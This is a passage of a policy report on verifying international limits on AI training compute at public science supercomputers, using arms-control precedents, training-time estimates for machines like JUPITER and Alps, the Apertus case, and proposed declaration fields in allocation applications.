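South Korea's undeclared experiments show how much a laboratory can do with very little material. In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute enriched uranium by vaporizing it and using lasers to separate out the uranium-235, according to the Arms Control Association. South Korea had had a safeguards agreement in force since 1975, but it did not report this work at the time. In February 2004 it brought into force an Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare more of its nuclear research. It disclosed the experiments on August 23, in connection with its first declaration under that protocol, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

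South Korean scientists made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in ten experiments, one 75,000th of the 15 kg at the low end of the range for a uranium bomb. The experiments still showed that their laser method worked. The average enrichment was only about 10%, but *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) cites news reports that it peaked at almost 80%, close to weapons grade.

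According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute did not tell its ministry about the uranium until June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. The IAEA reported that the government said it had not known about the experiments.

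South Korea also disclosed earlier work. In the 1980s it made about 150 kg of natural uranium metal at three undeclared facilities and later used some of it in the laser experiments, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research*. In 1982 its scientists separated a small amount of plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* puts the amount at 0.7 grams. South Korea had also refused the IAEA's repeated requests to take samples. The IAEA's Board treated the failure to report as a serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 2004).

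All these quantities were below the limits in paragraph 37, but South Korea still had to report them because the agency exempts material only when a state asks it to. If small experiments had been exempt automatically, the laser work would have been legal and would probably still be unknown. The closest equivalent in AI is a small training run that tests a much more efficient method, because what the developer learns matters far more than the amount of computation used.

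### Exemptions by purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in amounts that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification, but the convention sets no numerical limits. A limit would have been hard to choose because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. The convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

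The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and other biological products, which secretly developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its institutes did real medical research, so a visitor to one of them would have found work that matched the official purpose.

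In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. Governments later drafted an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

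Peaceful nuclear explosions made purpose even harder to judge, because there is no physical difference between a charge that can dig a canal and one that can destroy a city. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear charges to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promised to share the benefits with other countries. On May 18, 1974, India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

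The United States and the Soviet Union tried to solve this problem with access to the sites. Their Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as for weapons tests, so a government could not set off a larger individual explosion by calling it peaceful. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could measure each one separately. Each country had to tell the other the purpose, place and planned yield of every explosion in advance, and had to admit the other's observers to the site for groups above 150 kilotons. An agreed statement added that testing a new explosive did not count as a peaceful application, so developers had to do it at the weapons test sites, under the rules for weapons.

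The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion, so no one ever used its observers. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, takes the simpler approach of banning all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, although a future review conference could consider permitting peaceful ones if a member asked.

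### Solvents in small bottles

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists need some of these chemicals as solvents or for calibrating instruments, so in 1994 the parties exempted laboratory and analytical uses, at first only for 1996 and 1997. Suppliers had to sell the chemicals at high purity, in cylinders or resealable containers smaller than 3 liters or in glass ampoules of 10 milliliters or less, with labels restricting them to laboratory use. Governments had to report the amounts each year.

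The packaging deterred misuse of the exemption even if no one inspected purchases, because a company that wanted to refill industrial refrigerators would have had to buy thousands of small, expensive containers.

The parties also narrowed the exemption as chemists found substitutes. In 1999 they decided to remove three uses, including a common test for oil in water. They renewed the rest of the exemption repeatedly, usually for a few years at a time, and in 2018 extended it indefinitely while keeping the right to review it.

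### Rules for a computing exemption

These cases suggest that an exemption for scientific computing needs a limit for each site and another for each state. Suppose an agreement exempted clusters of up to 16 H100s, the size at which the MIRI draft begins to regulate hardware. A government could set up a thousand of them. Together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days at the 40% efficiency used earlier, although the slow connections between them would make a single training run much harder. With a national limit of 1,000 exempt H100s, the same amount of computation would take a month.

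That total would allow only 62 clusters of 16 chips, too few for a country with hundreds of universities. Its government would have to ration them or declare any clusters beyond the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every state, large or small, the same 1 tonne, which is tolerable because few laboratories need nerve agents. A computing agreement might have to adjust the total to the number of researchers, which would give large countries more room to cheat.

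Operators of larger machines should declare more. The operator of a small cluster might report nothing, the operator of a larger one its chips and main uses once a year, and the operator of a national machine its full design and planned work. The 2005 change to the small quantities protocol suggests that declarations should start when a center decides to buy a supercomputer, so that inspectors have years to agree on procedures. By analogy with paragraph 38 of INFCIRC/153, an exempt cluster should lose its exemption if its owner connects it to a larger machine for joint work. Inspectors should keep the right to visit exempt sites because they otherwise cannot check that a site is still small enough to qualify.

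An exemption should also expire unless the parties renew it. The early laboratory exemption under the Montreal Protocol would have lapsed without renewal, whereas the agency is still asking states to give up a text that its Board found inadequate in 2005. For computing, renewal every two or three years would let negotiators adjust the limits, and a center would at least know the review date when it ordered a supercomputer.

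A declared purpose should never be enough by itself to qualify for an exemption, but it can help narrow an exemption that already has a size limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, does not apply its 100 g exemption to protective work. A computing agreement could similarly require a declaration for even a small run that tests new training methods for general-purpose models, while exempting small weather and materials models and runs that only repeat published methods.

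### Where computing differs from chemicals and plutonium

Nuclear accounting depends on having material left to measure. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 88 kg, the missing 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", and the operator has to explain it. Measurement errors make the result less certain, but inspectors can still weigh the remaining plutonium months after someone took some.

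Computing leaves no material behind for an inspector to weigh. A center with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million GPU-hours to use in a year, and at the end of the year all 10,000 chips are still in their racks, whether they modeled ocean currents or trained a language model. An inspector who arrives then can learn how the chips were used only from records and files, which the center may have altered. Unless someone outside the center's control protected those records as the jobs ran, the inspector has no independent evidence to compare with the center's account.

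Under Article 11 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end once the agency determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, because it can no longer go into a bomb. A training run, by contrast, becomes dangerous once it has used up its computing time, because the developer then has the model. An agreement on AI training would therefore have to keep rules on the finished weights as well as on the chips.

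Computing is also easier to combine across sites. Someone who collects nerve agent from a hundred laboratories has to move it, and inspectors or police may intercept a shipment. A developer can train a model at one site, save the weights, and continue at the next. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Ten sites that each contribute 10²³ FLOP would produce a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and each site's operator could truthfully report staying below 10²⁴. A computing equivalent of the rule for combining nuclear shipments over three months would therefore have to count every operation used to train the model, at any site, since training began.

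AI models are also harder to limit than chemical weapons because they are easy to copy. A 1-tonne ceiling on nerve agent makes sense because 2 tonnes can do more harm than 1, and inspectors can watch a state destroy the excess. If a government trains a model above the limit and then deletes it in front of inspectors, it cannot prove that no copies remain. This makes a model more like bacteria in a vial than plutonium, and of the treaties' exemptions, the one for biological weapons failed worst. Verifiers would have to detect a prohibited training run before it finished, which gives them weeks or months.

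Schedule 1 chemicals have limited commercial uses, so the OPCW can concentrate on a small number of sites. By contrast, nearly all work on a scientific supercomputer is permitted, so inspectors would have to look through a large amount of legitimate work to find anything prohibited.

The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of chemical or biological agents. A competent chemist can make nerve agent from simpler chemicals, but no university can make an H100, and chips do not multiply in storage as pathogens can. The most applicable treaty rule may be the one on reaction vessels in paragraph 9, which limits equipment instead of output. Counting a site's chips gives an upper limit on what it could have trained, even if every declaration is false.

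## What public supercomputers can train and have trained

To turn a chip count into an upper limit on training, an inspector needs only the speed of one chip. An H100 running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The time for a run is then:

time in seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²)

A university cluster with 256 H100s delivers about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It would reach the MIRI draft's monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP in 1.1 days and the draft's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 114 days. A national machine with 24,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 hours, 10²⁵ in 12 days and 10²⁶ in about four months.

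Public supercomputers vary widely in size. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used 256 H100s together to train a 350-million-parameter model on binary code (*Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). JUPITER in Germany has 23,536 GH200s (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026). A GH200 combines an H100-class GPU and an ordinary processor in one package.

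### Training times on current machines

The table shows the results of the same formula for eight public machines, from smallest to largest. For processors other than the H100 and GH200, H100-equivalents are based on peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Processors | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France (newest part) | 1,456 H100 | 1,456 | 20 days | 201 days | 5.5 years |
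| Fugaku, Japan | 158,976 CPUs | 2,100 | 14 days | 138 days | 3.8 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 GH200 | 5,448 | 5.4 days | 54 days | 1.5 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 10,752 | 2.7 days | 27 days | 9 months |
| LineShine, China | 45,360 CPUs | 11,100 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 9 months |
| Frontier, US | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 14,600 | 2 days | 20 days | 7 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23,536 | 30 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
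| Aurora, US | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 54,000 | 13 hours | 5.5 days | 55 days |

El Capitan, the American weapons laboratory machine, would come just below Aurora, with about 45,000 H100-equivalents.

The times are least reliable for the machines with unusual hardware. Aurora's 16-bit peak is almost four times Frontier's, yet the two ran at nearly the same speed on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that mixes short and long number formats. LineShine, which opened in Shenzhen in 2026, has no GPUs. Its processors have built-in matrix units, which give the machine a 16-bit peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). But Tom's Hardware reports only 1.54 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s when 20,480 of its nodes trained a model that compresses satellite data. That is 16% of those nodes' peak, and at that speed LineShine would need 7.5 days, not 2.6, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.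 An inspector would be wise to plan for 2.6 days, because the software for a new processor usually improves.

LineShine is also a problem for any agreement that counts only accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude ordinary processors from their analysis and say that further research is needed on whether such chips could produce a violation. LineShine's matrix units suggest that they could. The MIRI draft would probably cover LineShine, as it would Fugaku.

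Public rankings are a poor substitute for an inspector's own count. In June, TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by their speed on an FP64 benchmark, put LineShine first and JUPITER fifth, although JUPITER has twice LineShine's 16-bit peak. Owners also choose whether to submit their machines. In its November edition, TOP500 (2026) noted that no other large Chinese system had been reported. Yet *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes runs on another large Chinese system, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in total. The paper does not name the accelerator. If each accelerator were half as fast as an H100, the machine would roughly match JUPITER.

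It is also hard to estimate how much training the newest American systems could do. Doudna at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Vision and Veritas at Los Alamos, will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, but NVIDIA (2026) doesn't give chip counts for the machines. It advertises more than 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second of "AI for science" from one rack of up to 144 GPUs. That is about 49 times an H100's 16-bit peak for each GPU, so the figure almost certainly refers to 4-bit numbers and can't be used in the formula above.

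### Machines over a speed limit

*A Narrow Path* would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. JUPITER's 16-bit peak is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so it would exceed the limit even if it ran only climate models. Alps would exceed the limit by 6%, and its owner could comply by removing 641 chips.

Whether a machine breaks such a rule depends heavily on the number format. JUPITER reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the FP64 benchmark, a tenth of the limit. Slides from the computing center, in Regione Emilia-Romagna's *JUPITER and Its AI Factory*, give 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, eight times the limit. A limit that did not name a format would lead to disputes over almost every large scientific machine.

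A limit on total training computation raises the opposite difficulty, because a prohibited run can be a very small part of a machine's work. At 40% of peak, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.3% of what JUPITER can do in a year and 0.7% of what Alps can. Failed jobs and maintenance can easily account for more than that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a third of JUPITER's year, and hundreds of scientists would notice their jobs waiting for months. The users of a shared machine therefore provide some protection against a very large secret run, but almost none against one that just exceeds MIRI's limit.

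### Distance from the frontier

When JUPITER opened in September 2025, the center's director, Thomas Lippert, said that the most complex AI models could now be trained (EuroHPC JU, 2025). JUPITER could repeat a run the size of GPT-4's in about a month. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. JUPITER would need 20 months to do that, with no other users.

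Developers publish little about the size of their runs, so figures for the latest models are uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the largest runs have doubled in size every six months for a decade. If that has continued, they would now exceed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take JUPITER about ten years.

Private companies own far more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The eight machines in the table add up to about 123,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.6% of that count if each chip in it equals one H100, and less if the chips are faster on average. A private cluster of 200,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

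A planned machine called Solstice would change this comparison. The US Department of Energy announced it in October 2025 as a partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle that would give Argonne National Laboratory 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Each Blackwell has a 16-bit peak a little over twice the H100's. At 40% of peak, Solstice would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days and 10²⁷, the highest prohibition limit in any of the drafts, in about four months. The science machines of 2026 are too small to matter under a high limit, but their successors may not be.

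### Language models on public machines

Researchers have trained large language models on public supercomputers since at least 2022. That spring, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on an older part of Jean Zay. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces BLOOM's documentation, which lists 384 NVIDIA A100 chips and 350 billion tokens of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. It took about three and a half months, and Jean Zay's newer H100s could do the same work in a week.

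The table lists some of the runs since then, with FLOP calculated by the same rule. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only the active ones.

| Model | Machine | Chips used | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay | 384 A100 | 176 billion | 350 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B (2023) | Summit, US | 3,072 V100 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² |
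| Poro (2024) | LUMI, Finland | 512 MI250X | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10²³ |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Fugaku | 13,824 CPUs | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| ALIA-40B (2025) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | up to 2,048 H100 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps | up to 4,096 GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Aurora | 1,536 GPU Max | 1 billion active | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² |
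| Mula-220B-A10B (2026) | Aurora | up to 6,144 GPU Max | 10 billion active | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |

Researchers from Sapienza University of Rome trained Minerva 7B on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, using about 2.5 trillion tokens and roughly 10²³ FLOP. Argonne is developing AuroraGPT, a family of language models for scientists, on its Aurora supercomputer.

Several of these machines were poorly suited to AI training. Fugaku has no GPUs, and Summit's V100 chips lacked the 16-bit format that developers now prefer because it copes better with very large and very small numbers. *RedPajama* (2024) had to use ordinary FP16, rescale the numbers to keep training stable, and make smaller weight updates, but still completed its training. An agreement therefore should not treat a machine as harmless just because its chips are old or awkward for AI.

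The Aurora runs show why an inspector shouldn't judge a run by the size of the model. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, trained the largest model in the table, with 220 billion parameters, but used the least computation. They stopped after 100 billion tokens because they wanted to test their software at scale. The run stayed below even MIRI's monitoring limit. If they had continued to the 4 trillion tokens they used for their small models, the same program on the same chips would have used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. They also found that the software kept about 90% of its efficiency when they went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (each Aurora GPU has two), almost a tenth of the machine.

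Chip time can also be a misleading measure of training compute. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a three-month French campaign on Jean Zay that used 574,564 H100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 2.3 trillion tokens. The rule gives just under 10²³ FLOP, so the chips averaged only about 5% of their peak. At 40%, the same GPU-hours could have supported a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to MIRI's prohibition limit. The figures in *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) imply similarly low utilization, about 8%, for a set of brain-imaging models trained on JUPITER. If a center declares a small, inefficient run, an inspector who sees only the GPU-hours can't rule out a larger, efficient one.

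### Apertus

The largest run in the table is also the best documented. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus to give the public a language model whose data and methods anyone can examine. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. The rule gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

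In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% more, from a detailed count. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 chips, which implies that the chips averaged about 32% of their peak speed while training. They think a center with a working setup would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions, which lowers the average to 21% of peak. At 40%, the run would take 48 days.

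Measurements from a second campaign confirm that 40% of peak is optimistic for a shared machine. In 2026, the developers trained the same model on a further 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds between 20% and 33% of peak in the main phases, partly because CSCS limits the power of each chip. Starting jobs, saving the model and recovering from failures slowed the 70-billion-parameter run by about another 30%. A public center training at these speeds would need roughly two to three times as long as the first table gives. For verification, 40% is still the safer assumption, since a government that wanted to cheat could assign better engineers.

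The drafts would treat Apertus very differently:

- The MIRI draft would prohibit it, because the run is almost seven times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow it, at two-thirds of their ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.
- *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would not require a license for the run itself, since they begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. But both would license or monitor a machine as fast as Alps, and the first would prohibit it.

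*A Narrow Path* would thus let the Swiss train Apertus but not own the computer on which they did it.

The 2026 campaign, which taught an existing public model to read images, would also break the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the extra training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion extra tokens.

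The paper that contains the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both took less computation than Apertus but are much better at mathematics and programming.

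### What the scheduler recorded

A training run of this size appears on a shared machine as a series of smaller jobs. CSCS limited the Apertus jobs to 48 hours, and each job submitted the next before it ended. Even at 40% of peak, 4,096 chips can do only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 48 hours, so no single job could have passed MIRI's prohibition limit. In the 2026 campaign, the three main phases of the larger model's training took 734 hours on 2,048 chips, split into 101 pieces. An inspector would have to recognize that the jobs belonged to one model, because comparing each job with the limit separately would have shown no violation.

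Other users made the pattern even less regular. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, and the Apertus team trained only at night and on weekends. The team's reservation grew from about 150 nodes to 600 during the Apertus project. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains that CSCS can move nodes between its climate, simulation and AI platforms by changing labels in its management software. An inspector's list of the AI platform's nodes might therefore be outdated within two months.

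The 2026 campaign's logs also cover only part of its computing time. Xu and colleagues count about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs, but the whole project received 9 million. The logged runs exclude work such as post-training, evaluation and small experiments, all of which is normal in AI development. Still, the remaining 7 million GPU-hours would have been enough to train the original Apertus again.

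### Open research or proof of ability

Apertus seems like the kind of work that an exemption should protect. The developers published the weights, the training code, the data preparation scripts and many intermediate versions of the model. A verifier could repeat the training between two successive versions and see whether the result matches, a check of the kind that Scher and Thiergart propose for compute accounting. Few commercial developers offer anything similar. The model also seems to pose little danger. Xu and colleagues write that its limited capability, more than its safety training, is the main defense against misuse.

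But the same project showed that a scientific center can carry out a run that one of the drafts would prohibit, which was not obvious beforehand. Coles and colleagues describe crashes from a Linux bug, slow storage, and network delays that grew worse as they added chips. Their engineers worked with NVIDIA and HPE, which built the machine's network, to solve these problems, and some of the fixes are now in publicly available software. When similar network problems appeared in 2026, the team solved them faster because it had seen them before. Another center that wanted to train a model of this size, openly or not, would start with much of the work already done.

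Apertus's limited ability is also weak evidence about what Alps could produce. Its developers used only openly available data and removed text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including text collected before they objected. A secret project could ignore those restrictions and copy the methods behind stronger models of the same size.

A secret project might also go unnoticed from outside. During web crawling for Apertus, internet providers raised alarms because the requests from CSCS resembled an attack meant to overload their networks. But the finished training text took up only 63 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives, so a government could collect that much text elsewhere and carry it to the supercomputer.

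Because Apertus is open, its training run is easy to verify, but that openness doesn't show how the machine was used the rest of the time. An exemption could reasonably require publication of large public runs, as long as inspectors also account for the hours when no published run took place.

European researchers may soon train a model with more compute than Apertus used. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open models for European languages, announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. On H100-class chips running at 40% of peak, 10 million GPU-hours would amount to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real figure will be lower, because LUMI and Leonardo have older chips and the project will not use all its hours on one model. But a single run that used most of the grant could come close to 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in three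 of the drafts. With the work spread over four countries, no single center's records would show the run's full size.

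## Allocation applications as declarations of use

Almost every large project on a public science machine begins with a written application that states the purpose of the work, the software and the computing hours requested. Inspectors could treat these applications as a first set of declarations, with little extra work for scientists. But the people who award computing time judge the quality of the science and whether the team can use the machine well, so they don't ask for most of the figures that a training limit depends on.

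In the United States, the Department of Energy awards most of the time on Frontier and Aurora through two competitions. INCITE gets up to 60% and supports very large projects in any field of science. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) gets 10% to 30% and favors work that serves the department's mission. ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation funds, allocates time on university machines. In Europe, EuroHPC awards the EU's share of time on its machines, mainly through Regular Access and Extreme Scale Access for large science projects.

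### From the call to the final report

Suppose a university group wants to simulate how lithium ions move through solid battery materials, and plans to train a small neural network to speed up the simulations. It asks INCITE for 600,000 node-hours on Aurora in 2027. A node-hour is one node used for one hour, and each Aurora node has six GPUs. The request is near the low end of the 500,000 to 2 million node-hours that INCITE expects to award per project on each machine.

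The group first needs evidence that its software runs well on Aurora, and it can ask Argonne for a little discretionary time to collect some. Between April 8 and June 15, 2026, it submits a one-page summary, a narrative of up to 15 pages, a staffing plan and short biographies that list each researcher's collaborators from the past five years. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires the narrative to describe the methods, software libraries, data needs and planned runs. The narrative must also include speed measurements from the code the group will use, not a related one. A separate table divides the work into milestones and gives the machine, node-hours, storage, software, tasks and dates for each. The group does not have to document its funding.

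Staff at the computing centers assess whether the group is ready to use the machine, and an international panel of scientists reviews the research. A committee of managers from the two centers then picks the winners, mainly by potential scientific impact, and expects to announce them in November. Each participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers get access.

During 2027 the group sends INCITE periodic reports, such as quarterly ones, and a year-end report. If it has a multiyear award, it must submit a renewal proposal for each further year, as INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* explain. Reviewers then check whether the group met its milestones, is on track for the next ones and has changed the project's scope. The listed criteria don't cover what individual jobs computed.

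Several fields in ALCC's application would help a verifier more than those in INCITE's. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information* asks for the project's funding, the award number and a contact at the sponsor. Applicants also state the number of nodes per run, the expected duration and any other computing time they hold for the same project, which could reveal a training run divided among several machines. The department's program managers and outside experts review the proposals.

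EuroHPC's Regular Access awards last a year and range from 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours, while Extreme Scale awards range from 100,000 to 3 million. Review takes about four months for Regular Access and longer for Extreme Scale, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). A committee of scientists and engineers ranks the Regular Access proposals, and the winners must submit a final report within three months of finishing. EuroHPC JU (2025) provides templates for the project plan, progress report and final report. If a team fails to submit its final report, EuroHPC may reject future proposals from anyone in the research group, according to a rule quoted in a University of Stuttgart guide.

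ACCESS requires little more than a short description for a small project, and only larger requests go to a review panel. Below the top level, researchers receive credits that they later exchange for time on a machine of their choice. They may therefore apply without stating where the work will run.

### Awards and the share for AI

INCITE (2025) selected 75 projects for 2026 from 143 proposals, which together requested more than 141 million node-hours. The announcement does not give the total awarded, but it can be estimated from ALCC's allocation. ALCC gets at most 30% of the available time, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* lists 36 million node-hours for it on Frontier and Aurora in 2026–27. INCITE gets 60%, which should then be at least 72 million node-hours. If both machines ran nonstop all year, INCITE's share would be 105 million node-hours.

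ALCC awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in July 2025 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025). EuroHPC awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects across all its access routes in its first five years (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

INCITE's announcement gives no share for AI. Five of the ten projects it highlights involve AI, judging by their descriptions, but a press office may favor topical work. A count based on titles would not help much either. INCITE (2026) publishes a one-page sheet for each award, with the title, investigators, field, machine, node-hours and a summary, and the sheets show how little the label "AI" reveals:

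- A geothermal project has "AI-Controlled" in its title, but its stated goal is to simulate flow and heat in rock.
- A chemistry project will calculate reaction rates that might later help others train AI models.
- A drug discovery project with 1.3 million Aurora node-hours will run quantum simulations of RNA and then train a foundation model, FeNNix-Bio, on the results. A foundation model is a broad model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The sheet does not give the model's size or the share of hours for training.
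- A project on tungsten for fusion reactors will simulate the motion of atoms. Many groups now use a trained neural network to calculate the forces between atoms, but the summary doesn't say whether this one does.

The missing details matter because even an INCITE award at the bottom of the usual range could be enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would prohibit. At 40% of peak, a run would reach the draft's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with about 138,000 node-hours on Aurora or 450,000 on Frontier. One 2026 project has 1 million Aurora node-hours to build foundation models for materials, and it would exceed the limit if it spent 14% of them training a single model at that efficiency.

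### The fields a verifier would need

The table compares the information in INCITE and ALCC applications with what a verifier would want to know. The costs are rough estimates for a team that already has a test version of its model.

| What a verifier needs | What applicants give now | What is missing | Cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a run trains parameters | Methods and software, in prose | A yes or no for each milestone | Minutes |
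| Model size | No specific field | Total parameters, and those active per example | Minutes |
| Amount of training data | Storage needs in terabytes | Type of data, number of tokens or examples, number of passes | About an hour |
| Planned FLOP | Node-hours | An estimate for each model, with the number format | One or two hours and a short test run |
| Starting model | No specific field | Name, version and FLOP already used to train it | Minutes for a documented model, but sometimes impossible for others |
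| Where the weights go | Storage and publication plans | Location of copies, recipients and release date | An hour at first, much more if someone must track copies |
| Which jobs belong to one model | Planned runs, with nodes per run in ALCC | A shared label on all of a model's training jobs | A small change to the center's scheduler |

If the extra fields took half a day per project, the 75 INCITE teams would together spend about 38 working days on them. Teams that only run simulations could answer "no" to the first question and skip most of the rest.

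A center can already calculate an upper limit on FLOP from the node-hours, but the actual total may be far lower, as it was for the French Lucie run. The planned FLOP and the short test run would narrow the estimate.

Applicants' answers about their training data would be harder to check than their answers about the size of a run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that computing providers can probably distinguish training from inference, and estimate the size of a run, from information they largely already have. To verify the kind of training data, they would need access to the customer's code and data. A public center can more easily insist on this than a cloud company, because it can make access a condition of free computing time. ALCC already requires a description of the code or a link to it.

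INCITE lets a company keep its results private if it pays the full cost, but it forbids proprietary information in the proposal. A declaration for a proprietary project would need a confidential route to the verifier. Otherwise, companies that don't intend to publish a model's size or weights would probably leave those fields blank.

### A one-page declaration

The battery group could attach the following page to its INCITE application. The figures are invented but realistic for such a project.

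| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Lithium transport in solid battery materials |
| Responsible | Principal investigator and four co-investigators at two universities |
| Funding | National Science Foundation grant, with number and program contact |
| Machine and period | Aurora, January to December 2027 |
| Total request | 600,000 node-hours |
| Quantum calculations | 150,000 node-hours, up to 256 nodes per job, FP64, no training |
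| Simulations of atomic motion | 430,000 node-hours, up to 2,400 nodes per job; these use the trained model but do not change its weights |
| Tests and failed jobs | 17,500 node-hours |
| Training | 2,500 node-hours, up to 16 nodes per job, mostly 16-bit |
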